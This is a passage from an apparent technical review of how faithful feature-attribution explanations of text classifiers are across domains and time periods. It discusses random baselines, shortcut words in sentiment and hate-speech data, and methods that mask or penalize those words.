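They compared five attribution methods: attention, scaled attention (attention weights multiplied by their gradients), input times gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a blank input. Each score is an average over explanations made up of the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

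Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to be less faithful out of domain, but many scores rose, mostly for comprehensiveness. Across 60 combinations of method, source and target, comprehensiveness was higher than in the source domain in 41 and sufficiency was higher in 21. The table averages their comprehensiveness scores over all sources and targets.

| Method | In domain | Out of domain | Margin over random, in domain | Margin over random, out of domain |
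|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled attention | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Attention | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DeepLift | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | 0.18 | 0.22 | – | – |

Random explanations also scored higher out of domain in 10 of the 12 combinations. A better choice of words can't explain a rise that also occurs with randomly chosen words, so Chrysostomou and Aletras call the higher scores misleading. They recommend using an attribution method out of domain only if it beats the random baseline there.

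The rescaling may explain part of the rise. If the gap in predicted probability between the full text and a blank input shrinks from 0.6 to 0.3 on the new domain, a word removal that lowers the probability by 0.2 scores 0.67 instead of 0.33. Scores for removing random words would rise in the same way.

For the classifier trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 on Yelp to 0.45 on SST, but its margin over random words fell from 0.09 to 0.04 because the random score rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41. With only the top 2% of tokens, scaled attention scored slightly below random on SST (0.46 against 0.47). Even with longer explanations included, some methods did no better than random. When the classifier trained on instrument reviews was tested on pantry reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, against 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for attention.

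On average, though, the margins over random hardly changed. The choice of method made a far larger difference than the change of domain.

The margin also depends on the target texts, whatever the training data. For the IMDB classifier, scaled attention beat random by 0.32 on IMDB reviews and by 0.19 on SST sentences. The classifier trained on SST had a similar margin of 0.20 on the same sentences, so the smaller margin seems to come from the sentences rather than from a loss of faithfulness. A classifier trained on the target domain is therefore a useful second baseline.

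These domain changes were milder than the audit's. F1 stayed between 84% and 91% when classifiers moved among SST, IMDB and Yelp, whose reviews share much of the vocabulary of praise and complaint. The experiment also left out gradient saliency, the method used to produce the audit's word lists. The most similar method tested, input times gradient, was better than random by only 0.04 out of domain.

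### Stable rankings that were less useful

Chrysostomou and Aletras also compared the top tokens that two separately trained classifiers gave for the same text. They then tested whether those tokens were useful by training a new BERT classifier on only the top tokens from the classifier trained on the same domain. The table shows the results for IMDB reviews with the top 2% of tokens. The full text gave an F1 of 91.1%.

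| Method | Agreement with SST-trained model | Agreement with Yelp-trained model | F1 of new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.43 | 59.7% |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.43 | 59.8% |
| DeepLift | 0.15 | 0.09 | 87.2% |
| Scaled attention | 0.13 | 0.08 | 87.9% |

The most stable rankings produced by far the worst classifiers. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that low agreement means less reliance on spurious patterns in the training data, but they didn't test this. Zafar and colleagues' results suggest a simpler explanation, that the stable rankings may depend mostly on the pretrained encoder, which all these classifiers share.

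The F1 scores show that the selected words carry information about the label, but not that the original classifier relied on them. DeepLift did very well on F1 even though its comprehensiveness barely exceeded the random baseline.

### Texts from later years

Vocabulary also changes over time. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT on older texts, then explained its predictions for texts from the same period and from two later periods. They tested eight attribution methods: the five above, LIME, and two approximations of SHAP (GradientSHAP and DeepLiftSHAP). The six tasks covered news topics, two kinds of fact-checking and three kinds of review.

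They divided each faithfulness score by the random score for the same texts, so a ratio below 1 is worse than random. The table gives the comprehensiveness ratios for scaled attention, the method that held up best.

| Task | F1, same period | F1, latest period | Ratio, same period | Ratio, next period | Ratio, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | 89.1% | 85.5% | 2.95 | 2.96 | 3.08 |
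| Truth of short statements (X-FACT) | 38.2% | 38.2% | 1.64 | 1.74 | 1.58 |
| Misinformation stories (FactCheck) | 71.1% | 73.5% | 2.85 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| Digital music reviews | 69.3% | 58.2% | 2.71 | 2.63 | 2.52 |
| Pantry reviews | 69.6% | 68.1% | 2.14 | 2.13 | 2.12 |
| Yelp reviews | 60.3% | 61.0% | 2.52 | 2.30 | 2.27 |

Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beat the random baseline by a large margin in every setting, but their FactCheck results contradict this. Input times gradient and integrated gradients also usually beat the baseline, though not for sufficiency on digital music. GradientSHAP never beat it for sufficiency in either later period, and LIME failed to beat it in half of those cases.

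Accuracy was a poor guide to how faithful the explanations were. On FactCheck, F1 barely changed, but faithfulness dropped to about the random level. On digital music, F1 fell by 11 points, but faithfulness fell only a little.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at which words appeared most often in the scaled-attention explanations. On FactCheck, *video*, *social* and *post* replaced *web*, *site* and *published*. On Yelp, *delicious*, *nice* and *amazing* stayed common, while *experience* and *pretty* became more frequent. Zhao and colleagues interpret both changes as reflecting a real shift in the texts. This is plausible for Yelp, where the explanations still did more than twice as well as random. On FactCheck, the later explanations were hardly better than random by comprehensiveness, so the new words may be frequent in the later stories but have little influence on the predictions.

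The researchers distrust sufficiency altogether. They trained new classifiers to reproduce the original model's predictions from each method's top words. On later Yelp reviews, the classifier trained on DeepLift's words matched about 80% of those predictions, while the one trained on words from input times gradient matched only 55%, even though input times gradient had the higher sufficiency. I am less sure that the measure is at fault, because a new classifier can learn to use fragments that the original model handles badly.

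### Film reviews and hateful tweets

Firmawan and Darnoto (2026), in *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, compared SHAP with attention-based explanations for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained one version of each model to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, and another to detect hate speech in tweets. The task therefore changes along with the domain, and no model is tested on texts from a domain it wasn't trained on.

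The test measured the average change in the model's confidence when the top-ranked tokens in 200 texts from each dataset were replaced with a mask token. The table gives the change in percentage points after masking five tokens.

| Model | Reviews, SHAP | Reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 31.7 | 37.4 | 23.5 |
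| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 19.7 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 25.1 |

SHAP did better than attention in every case, but the test is biased towards SHAP because SHAP scores tokens by masking them and recording the change in output, which is nearly what the test does. Ju and colleagues demonstrated this kind of bias with three attribution methods on film-review sentences. Leave-one-out ranked first when words were deleted, a method based on replacing words with likely alternatives ranked first when words were replaced that way, and the remaining method ranked first when the text was altered in a third way.

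Firmawan and Darnoto attribute the smaller changes on tweets to slang and missing context. Five tokens are about 2% of an average review and 24% of an average tweet, so one might expect larger changes on tweets. However, only 5.8% of the tweets are hate speech, and a prediction of "not hate" may not depend on any particular word. Without a random baseline, the results can't show whether the explanations are less faithful on tweets.

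The classifiers' performance is also in doubt. Labelling every tweet "not hate" would be 94.2% accurate, while the four models reached 85.1% to 91.3%. If 5.8% of tweets are hate speech, a model with 91.3% accuracy can't have a macro-F1 above about 76%, yet the reported figure is 89.8%. Either the test tweets had a different mix of classes or some of the figures are wrong.

For the cross-domain comparison, Firmawan and Darnoto wrote 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand", and calculated rank correlations between token rankings. Their formula compares the rankings from two explanation methods, SHAP and attention, so it should give one value for each trained model, but they report separate values for SHAP (0.55 to 0.64) and attention (0.36 to 0.47). They may instead have compared each method's rankings across the review and tweet models. Even then, a high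 correlation wouldn't obviously be good, since the words that indicate an opinion of a film may differ from those that indicate hate speech.

The correlations and the masking test rank the four models in opposite orders. DistilBERT has the highest correlation and the smallest changes in confidence, while DeBERTa has the lowest correlation and the largest changes. Four models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the result doesn't support treating stable word rankings as a sign of faithful ones.

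### Tests on newer language models

The 2022 experiments cover only BERT, so their evidence about particular models is now mainly of historical interest. Their case for a random baseline has held up better. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) used a random baseline to test explanations for seven generative models with up to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, removed the rest and measured how much of the original prediction survived. The win rate is the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance.

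On four English datasets, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method fell below 50%. Of these, 14 used gradients and four used attention. The gradient method often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

The results also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed words. For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted the other tokens and 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other examples. Most gaps were much smaller, and the removal method changed the verdict in five of 28 attention comparisons. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement usually gave higher rates on long film reviews. A difference in faithfulness between long Reddit posts and tweets could therefore come from the removal method.

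Deleting words creates unnatural texts that may be unlike any in the model's training data. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes softer tests that mask only part of each token's embedding, depending on the token's importance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is stricter and considers a masking test valid only if the model's training included masked texts. On a new platform, even the unaltered posts may be unlike an ordinary classifier's training data.

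Basu and Chakraborty varied the dataset and language but didn't train on one domain and test on another. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing transfer, although it concerns explanations that a model writes itself. Training a model on tweets from Sentiment140 to name its important words faithfully raised its faithfulness score by 0.072 on sentence pairs and 0.044 on news topics. Training it to explain itself by redacting or rewriting the text didn't carry over reliably to new tasks.

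### What removal tests and overlap scores each detect

Suppose the lists of most important words for anxiety on Reddit and Twitter share no words. If, on both platforms, removing the top words lowers the classifier's confidence far more than removing random words, the classifier probably relies on different words on each. If removing the Twitter words lowers confidence no more than removing random ones, the Twitter list is weak evidence of what the classifier relies on, and so is the lack of overlap. The same check is needed when the overlap is high, because the encoder alone can produce matching lists.

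Removal tests can't detect a change in which words matter. A classifier could rely on *therapist* on Reddit and *ugh* on Twitter and still get the same comprehensiveness score on both. Detecting the change requires comparing the words themselves.

All the removal tests above also examine one text at a time, while the overlap measure compares word lists for whole classes. Accurate explanations of individual posts can still produce a misleading list, depending on how researchers combine the scores. To test the list, researchers would have to remove its words from every post on each platform and compare the effect with that of removing other equally common words.

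## Using unstable words to find and remove shortcuts

Removing the top words from a post shows whether a classifier relies on them, but not whether it should. A film-review classifier may rely on both *wonderful* and *Spielberg*, because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews, but only *wonderful* expresses an opinion. *Spielberg* is a shortcut, and it will push the classifier towards the wrong label when a critic dislikes one of his films.

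Comparing datasets may help tell shortcuts apart from words that express sentiment. *Wonderful* should matter in reviews of films, restaurants and kitchen equipment, while *Spielberg* should matter only in film reviews. If so, the words to remove are the ones that lose their importance when the platform changes, and a low overlap between the important words on different platforms suggests that the classifier depends on shortcuts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) built a method on this idea in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* and asked people to check the words it found.

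### From important words to suspected shortcuts

Wang and colleagues trained BERT on about 67,000 examples from SST-2, the two-class version of the SST film reviews. To score each word, they took its attention weight for the marker token at the start of the text, averaged over the final layer's attention heads, and multiplied it by the probability of the predicted class. They made the score negative if the prediction was negative.

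The paper gives two versions of the next step, combining the scores for all occurrences of a word. The formula in its text divides every word's total by the same number, which amounts to ranking words by their sums, while its algorithm averages over each word's own occurrences. The researchers probably used averages, because they report that some very rare words got high scores by accident, as averaging tends to cause. They corrected for this with a penalty:

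$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1+c_t)}$$

Here $I_t$ is the word's score as a share of the total for all words, $c_t$ is the number of times it occurs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once needs an average score about 135 times as high to rank equally with a word that occurs 100 times. A word that occurs ten times needs a score 2.2 times as high, or 7.4 times as high if λ = 10.

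The formula can't rank positive and negative words together, because a negative share has no logarithm. The important words the paper lists for films all express praise, including *terrific*, *impeccable* and *heartfelt*.

The choice of λ also changes the list considerably. The top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 have an overlap of 0.56, which Wang and colleagues consider evidence that the method is "not very sensitive" to this setting. This figure appears to be the share of the 50 words that the two lists have in common, since some other values in the same table could not be Jaccard overlaps of two 50-word sets. If so, 22 of the 50 words changed, and the Jaccard overlap is 28/72, or 0.39. The model, texts and attention weights were the same for both lists, so a difference of this size can occur without a change of platform.

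To compare datasets, Wang and colleagues ran the film classifier on Yelp reviews, rescaled each dataset's scores to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one set from the other. They treated the words with the largest differences as suspected shortcuts.

These differences partly reflect how often people use a word. Suppose *delicious* has the same average attention score on both datasets, but occurs 1,000 times in restaurant reviews and ten times in film reviews. With λ = 4, the penalty alone lowers its score for films as much as dividing its average by three would. *Delicious* then looks unstable, just as *burgers* does, even though it's a good reason to classify a restaurant review as positive.

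Wang and colleagues try to solve this problem by replacing each suspected shortcut with synonyms. They take the synonyms from word embeddings designed for this purpose and from two reference databases, WordNet and DBpedia. If the classifier is about as accurate with *tasty* as with *delicious*, the method treats *delicious* as genuine and drops it from the list. If accuracy changes a lot, the word stays on the list. In one kitchen review, replacing *bread* with *loaf* changed the prediction from negative to positive.

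This test works only if the replacement means the same thing. In another example, the method replaced *iPhone* with *ipod*, which is a different product. A genuine word could also fail the test because its synonyms fit the sentence badly, and a brand name could pass because the classifier treats rival brands alike.

Finally, three crowd workers read sample sentences containing each remaining word and judged whether the word determined the sentiment. Words judged not to determine it counted as shortcuts.

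### How many of the unstable words were shortcuts

The table shows what share of the top 50 words the workers judged to be shortcuts at each stage. For the kitchen reviews, Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 80,000 Amazon reviews and compared its important words on kitchen and electronics products.

| Reviews | Most important words | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
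|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

For films, instability was almost useless as a sign of a shortcut. Of the 50 words whose importance fell most between film and restaurant reviews, 48 were words that people thought determined the sentiment. Replacing words with synonyms removed many of these, but only 16 of the 50 remaining words were shortcuts. For kitchen products, comparing datasets raised the number of shortcuts in the top 50 from 39 to 50.

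The difference probably comes from the choice of datasets. People praise saucepans and headphones in much the same terms, so the words that differ are mostly product and brand names, such as *Pyrex* and *Cuisinart*. Critics and diners praise things differently, and Wang and colleagues give *ambitious* and *delicious* as examples of words that are genuine signs of praise but belong to one domain. Instability is therefore a better sign of a shortcut when two datasets differ in topic but express the class in the same words. The Kaggle texts and tweets in Pall and Yadav's audit differ in both topic and wording, so *medication* could drop off the list for the same reason as *delicious*.

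The human check may also make the method look more precise than it is. Workers judged whether a word determined the sentiment, not whether the classifier relied on it too much. By that standard, *Tuesday* is a shortcut, and so, probably, are most words picked at random from the vocabulary. Wang and colleagues don't report a random baseline. They report that the kitchen shortcuts had an average importance of 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 1, but the heavy penalty for rare words stretches the bottom of that scale, so many ordinary words may also score high.

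Another problem is that the Yelp words may be on the list only because they are common in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews. As the paper describes the experiment, they come from the classifier trained on film reviews, without any labelled restaurant reviews. It therefore can't have learned from Yelp that *burgers* or *patio* goes with a good or bad rating.

Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar shares of shortcuts among the final 50 words, 34% for films and 60% for restaurants. The paper doesn't report whether the two methods found the same words.

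### What removing the words changed

If the words were harmful shortcuts, masking them should improve a classifier's accuracy on other datasets. Wang and colleagues masked the words that workers had confirmed as shortcuts, either in the training texts, the test texts or both. The table gives the accuracy for two of these options.

| Training data → test data | Nothing masked | Masked in training | Masked in both |
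|---|---|---|---|
| Films → kitchen | 87.43% | 87.72% | 87.76% |
| Films → electronics | 84.30% | 84.13% | 83.74% |
| Kitchen → films | 71.45% | 72.82% | 72.82% |
| Kitchen → electronics | 98.22% | 98.60% | 98.62% |
| Electronics → films | 73.05% | 74.08% | 74.08% |
| Electronics → kitchen | 98.79% | 98.79% | 98.80% |

The largest gain was about 1.4 percentage points, and the classifier trained on film reviews did slightly worse on electronics. The paper gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Removing unstable words without the human check would probably have worked less well, because it would also have removed genuine words.

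Before any masking, the kitchen classifier was 98.2% accurate on electronics, although workers had judged all of its 50 most unstable words to be shortcuts. It was only 71.5% accurate on films. A classifier can thus transfer very well even when its product words change completely, if the words people use to express opinions stay the same.

Accuracy on the kitchen reviews that contained the confirmed shortcuts also stayed at 99.15% when words were masked in training. The new classifier corrected some of the old one's errors on these reviews, so it must have made an equal number of new mistakes.

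Wang and colleagues also tested a case where the shortcuts were known in advance. The task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Earlier researchers had removed 90% of the biographies of female surgeons and male physicians so that gendered words would help predict the occupation. Six of the method's top ten words were on a list of 12 gendered words such as *she* and *his*, and its top 50 included nine of the 12.

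| Shortcuts masked in | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Gap (points) | Accuracy, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.02% | 99.50% | 5.48 | 97.46% |
| Test texts | 92.28% | 96.36% | 4.08 | 94.84% |
| Training texts | 93.26% | 92.40% | 0.86 | 92.66% |
| Both | 94.46% | 99.06% | 4.60 | 97.34% |

Masking the words in training cut the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.48 to 0.86 points, which Wang and colleagues present as a gain in fairness. But the gap shrank because the classifier became 7.1 points less accurate for women and slightly less accurate for men. Overall accuracy fell from 97.46% to 92.66%.

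Masking the words in both the training and test texts left most of the gap in place and overall accuracy nearly unchanged. The classifier never saw those words, so they can't explain the remaining gap. Other words in the biographies may also reveal gender. Masking only the training texts left a much smaller gap, perhaps partly because the test biographies then contained words the classifier had not seen in training.

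### Finding shortcuts within one dataset

*Delicious* is a problem because a difference between datasets doesn't show why a word matters. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) instead looks for evidence within one dataset, by considering whether a sentence's label would change if one of its words were replaced.

They started with the words that had the largest weights in a simple classifier. For each sentence containing such a word, they searched for the most similar context without it, comparing the five words on either side. For example, they matched a sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" with one about a film under the direction of somebody called Kevin. Both sentences were positive, so the name seems to make no difference. But when they matched "refreshing to see" with "rare to see", the first sentence was positive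 and the second negative. The average effect of a word *w* is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s\,:\,w \in s} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

where $y_s$ is the label of a sentence containing the word (1 or −1), $y_{s^*}$ is the label of its closest match, and *N* is the number of sentences. Some words have no good match, so Wang and Culotta didn't rely on this number alone. They combined it with measures of how close the matches were and trained a second classifier to sort words into genuine and spurious, using words that they had labelled by hand.

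| | Film sentences | E-book reviews | Toxic comments | Toxic tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-labelled words | 264 | 219 | 113 | 117 |
| AUC, trained on the same dataset | 0.776 | 0.657 | 0.823 | 0.686 |
| AUC, trained on another dataset | 0.741 | 0.699 | 0.726 | 0.744 |

The word classifier did clearly better than guessing, and it worked about as well on words from a new dataset. Wang and Culotta write that toxic tweets were the exception, with a score 6% worse after transfer, but their figures show that the score improved by about 0.06 for toxic tweets and dropped by about 0.10 for toxic comments.

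They then removed the suspected words from the text classifier, starting with the most likely shortcuts. They separated test sentences where a shortcut misleads the classifier, such as a negative sentence with *spielberg*, from those where it helps. For film sentences, removing the words raised AUC by up to 20% where the shortcuts misled and lowered it by about 20% where they helped. The second group was larger, so performance across all the sentences gradually fell.

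Removing a shortcut therefore helps only if the correlation fails often enough on the new platform. This may be one reason for the small gains in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If *Cuisinart* doesn't appear in electronics reviews, it can't cause errors there, so removing it can't help much.

Classifiers restricted to a fixed dictionary of sentiment words did worse by about 0.05 to 0.2 on the study's performance measures, so the dictionary could not replace examining the dataset. Wang and Culotta note that it had no entry for *typo*, although typos are a real complaint about an e-book.

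Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, looked for traces that shortcuts leave in a model's embeddings. Before they trained RoBERTa on labelled reviews, the nearest neighbours of *movie* included *film* and *music*. They then trained the model on Amazon reviews selected so that every review containing *movie* was negative. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of *movie* included *disappointing* and *fooled*.

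Their spurious score measures this movement. For the *K* nearest neighbours of a word before training ($N_i^{\text{before}}$) and after it ($N_i^{\text{after}}$), it is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}})\right|$$

where $f^*$ is the probability that a reference classifier gives to one of the two classes when it reads the neighbour by itself. With *K* = 100, *movie* scored 67.4 after training on the selected reviews and 0.09 after training on an ordinary sample. *Film*, which the researchers hadn't tied to either class, scored 0.03 in both cases.

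This approach needs only one dataset, and it should treat *delicious* correctly, because the word starts out among other words of praise and would stay there. *Typo* might be harder, because training on e-book reviews could move it towards other complaints. The score would then penalize the word for moving, even though the classifier had learned something true.

On SST-2, workers judged 53% of the method's top 50 words to be shortcuts, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different annotators. The 53% also can't come from exactly 50 judged words, since that would be 26.5 words. The confirmed shortcuts also include *not* and *problem*. *Not* has no sentiment of its own, but it can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so a classifier that ignored it would misclassify *not good*.

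Chew and colleagues left the suspected words in and limited how far training could move the model from its original state, for example by freezing the encoder or penalizing changes to its weights. On Amazon reviews containing a planted shortcut, their best method raised accuracy to 92.9%, from 53.3% with ordinary training. That improvement is far larger than the 1.4 points that Wang and colleagues gained. But the planted words predicted the label perfectly in training and were common in the test reviews, and few natural shortcuts are likely to be so strong.

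### Penalizing source-specific words in hate-speech detection

Hate-speech collections contain strong natural shortcuts because researchers often gather them by searching for particular words. In the Waseem collection of tweets, *football* and *commentator* are associated with the hate label because many of the tweets attack women's role in sport. In *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022) tried to stop BERT from relying on such words.

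They first trained a simple classifier to tell the source texts from unlabelled target texts, and took the words that best identified the source. From these they kept only the words that also ranked high for hate or non-hate in BERT's attributions, averaged over each word's occurrences after dropping very common and very rare words. During the next round of training they penalized the attributions of the words that remained:

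$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\sum_{t}\phi(t)^2$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual training loss, φ(*t*) is the attribution of word *t*, and λ again sets the strength of the penalty. They updated the list after each round. Unlike masking, this leaves the word in the text and only discourages the model from giving it weight.

Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection*, instead chose the words from the classifier's mistakes. They ran the classifier on about 1,000 labelled target texts and collected words that ranked high in its errors but not in its correct predictions for the same class. They kept only those that were also important for that class in the source.

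The two papers use the same baseline and the same three collections. Waseem and HatEval contain tweets, and Vidgen contains texts that people wrote with a model in the loop. The table gives macro-F1 with DeepLift attributions, averaged over five runs. Before each experiment, BERT was also trained to predict missing words in unlabelled target texts.

| Source → target | No penalty | Words that differ in frequency | Source-specific, important words | Words behind target errors |
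|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Vidgen | 56.6 | 57.9 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Vidgen → HatEval | 66.2 | 67.1 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| HatEval → Waseem | 70.0 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 50.9 | 48.2 | 52.9 | 52.4 |
| Vidgen → Waseem | 61.4 | 60.4 | 63.6 | 64.7 |
| Waseem → Vidgen | 43.5 | 44.1 | 48.8 | 51.5 |
| **Average** | **58.1** | **57.9** | **60.5** | **60.8** |

Penalizing words only because their frequency differed between source and target didn't help on average. The penalties helped when Bose and colleagues also checked that a word mattered for the label or had contributed to errors, but the average gain was under three points. Both methods improved significantly on the baseline for the same four of the six pairs. Classifiers trained on Waseem still performed poorly on the other two collections.

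The source-specific method doesn't train on target labels, but the researchers used a small labelled sample from the target to choose its settings. Someone without labelled target posts might not get the same gains.

In separate experiments without the practice on target texts, penalizing attributions also worked slightly better than masking the same words. Average macro-F1 was 58.4 to 58.9 with penalties and 57.8 to 58.2 with masking, depending on the attribution method, compared with 57.3 with neither. Bose and colleagues had expected masking to remove useful information along with the shortcuts.

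The lists still mix different kinds of words. For classifiers trained on Waseem and tested on HatEval, the penalized words included *football*, *gaming* and *sexist*. *Football* has no particular connection with hate, but *sexist* may well be informative in a collection that includes hatred of women.

Hate-speech data also contain shortcuts that a comparison between datasets would probably miss, because a word's importance can be stable when several datasets share the same bias. *Women*, for example, is among the ten most frequent words in all three collections and could remain important in each. Yet Bose and colleagues give "Women are goddesses" as an example of a sentence that a classifier mistook for hate.

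A single list of shortcuts for each class may also be too coarse, since the same word can be misleading in one text and useful in another. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) selects tokens separately for each text. On tweets, ordinary RoBERTa gave the highest attributions to @mentions, numbers and abbreviations, while the new method spread attributions much more evenly. More even scores mean more near-ties, so the top-K overlap between platforms could fall even if the classifier transferred better.

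Lowering a word's attribution doesn't guarantee that the classifier has stopped using it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that attribution scores are too unreliable to train on alone. They discourage shortcuts while also training models to give robust explanations, and report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether such penalties make remaining bias harder to detect. They penalized hate-speech classifiers for relying on words that name a race, gender or religion. This consistently narrowed the differences between groups in how much toxic content the classifiers missed, usually with little loss of accuracy. But after some of these penalties, especially those on attention, attention scores became much worse at revealing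 which predictions were still biased. Leave-one-out deletion and most methods based on the length of a gradient vector still worked well. An explanation used to check a penalized classifier should therefore come from a different method than the one used in the penalty.

### Predicting which classifiers will transfer

If a classifier fails elsewhere because it relies on shortcuts, its attributions might reveal this without a large labeled target dataset. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tried to use only ten target examples to rank models that performed similarly on their training domain.

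In two of their tests, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. It may wrongly label "The manager knew the athlete" as following from any longer sentence that contains those words in that order. The researchers measured how much attribution the shared words received and expected a model with a higher score to do worse. In a third test, the model judges whether two sentences with the same words in a different order mean the same thing.

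The models in the table are versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of target data. The figures show how often each approach put two models in the right order, with SHAP as the attribution method. Guessing would be right about half the time.

| Test | Accuracy on ten examples | Best measure designed for the test | General attribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | 88.7% | 91.4% | 57–74% |
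| Shared word sequence | 90.6% | 91.3% | 50–69% |
| Shared clause | 81.6% | 87.1% | 51–75% |

Attributions did slightly better than counting correct answers on ten labelled examples, but only when the researchers already knew what mistake to look for and designed the measure around it. Their general measures, such as the difference between the highest attributions in the two sentences, were much less reliable. The overlap between two platforms' word lists resembles these general measures because it isn't designed around any particular shortcut.

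Attributions were most useful for separating models with nearly equal accuracy. In a synthetic task, two models had accuracies of 95% and 98% on the target data. Ranking them with ten labelled examples gave the right order 58% of the time, while ranking them with the attribution measure always did.

This advantage didn't carry over reliably to models with different architectures. When Singhal and colleagues compared RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa on the swapped-word test, selecting by one measure gave the better model in at least 99.8% of the samples for two pairs and in none for two others. The measure differed consistently between the models, but the difference had no consistent relation to how well they performed.

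The hate-speech study found a similar contrast. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues measured a prediction's unfairness by how much its probability changed when they replaced one group's name with another's. They tested whether high attribution on the original name identified the unfair predictions. For Qwen3-4B, a small decoder model, they ranked 4,000 predictions about race by gradient saliency on the original name. Replacing the name changed the probability by an average of 5.02 points in the top half and 0.09 points in the bottom half.

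For BERT, leave-one-out deletion worked best. This is unsurprising because deleting a group's name is very similar to replacing it, which is how the study measures unfairness. Qwen3-4B was much worse at identifying its own biased predictions. When asked directly, it flagged only 86 predictions as biased, and these were less unfair on average than the rest.

However, attributions did not reliably identify the fairest of several models. The researchers compared seven versions of each encoder and four of each decoder, with different methods for reducing bias. They averaged the attributions on group names over a few hundred validation examples and checked whether models with lower averages were fairer on the test set. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler approach of replacing the names in the validation examples and measuring how much the output changed, which also usually required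 less computation.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that methods for reducing bias also change how a model distributes its attributions, so scores from different models aren't comparable. Comparing platforms with one fixed classifier, as Pall and Yadav did, avoids this problem. Using the overlap to choose which of several classifiers to deploy on Twitter would still have this problem, and labelling even ten tweets may be a better use of the time.

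## Separating the causes of a low overlap

If the ten-word lists for Reddit and Twitter have only one word in common, the classifier may be relying on different evidence on each platform, but at least six other causes can produce the same low overlap. Several can act at once. The table lists each cause with a comparison that helps isolate it.

| Cause | Comparison | Result that points to this cause |
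|---|---|---|
| The source's top words don't occur in the target sample | Rank only words that occur in both samples | Overlap rises |
| People express the same idea in different words | Merge word forms and synonyms before ranking | Overlap rises |
| A word means different things on the two platforms | Compare the contexts in which it occurs | The contexts differ |
| Class shares, text lengths or labels differ | Match the samples on class and length, and label both by the same rules | Overlap rises |
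| The samples are too small | Compare two halves of a sample from one platform | The halves also overlap little |
| Training or the explanation method is noisy | Repeat with other seeds and methods | Overlap varies widely |
| The classifier relies on different evidence | Delete the source's top words from target texts | Predictions barely change |

People who call a classifier's important words unstable usually have the last cause in mind. It's also the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out the others first.

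### Separating the platform from the dataset

Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained classifiers to detect depression in individual users of several platforms. Performance dropped substantially when they moved a classifier from one platform to another. They also found confounding factors that can make a classifier look better than it is.

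A confound can affect word overlap as well as performance. Suppose the depressed users in a Reddit dataset wrote most of their posts in 2015 and the other users wrote theirs in 2018. Names from the 2015 news would help the classifier identify the depressed users and could appear among its most important words for depression. Those names would not be on the list from a Twitter dataset without this flaw, so the overlap would fall for a reason unrelated to how people write on either site.

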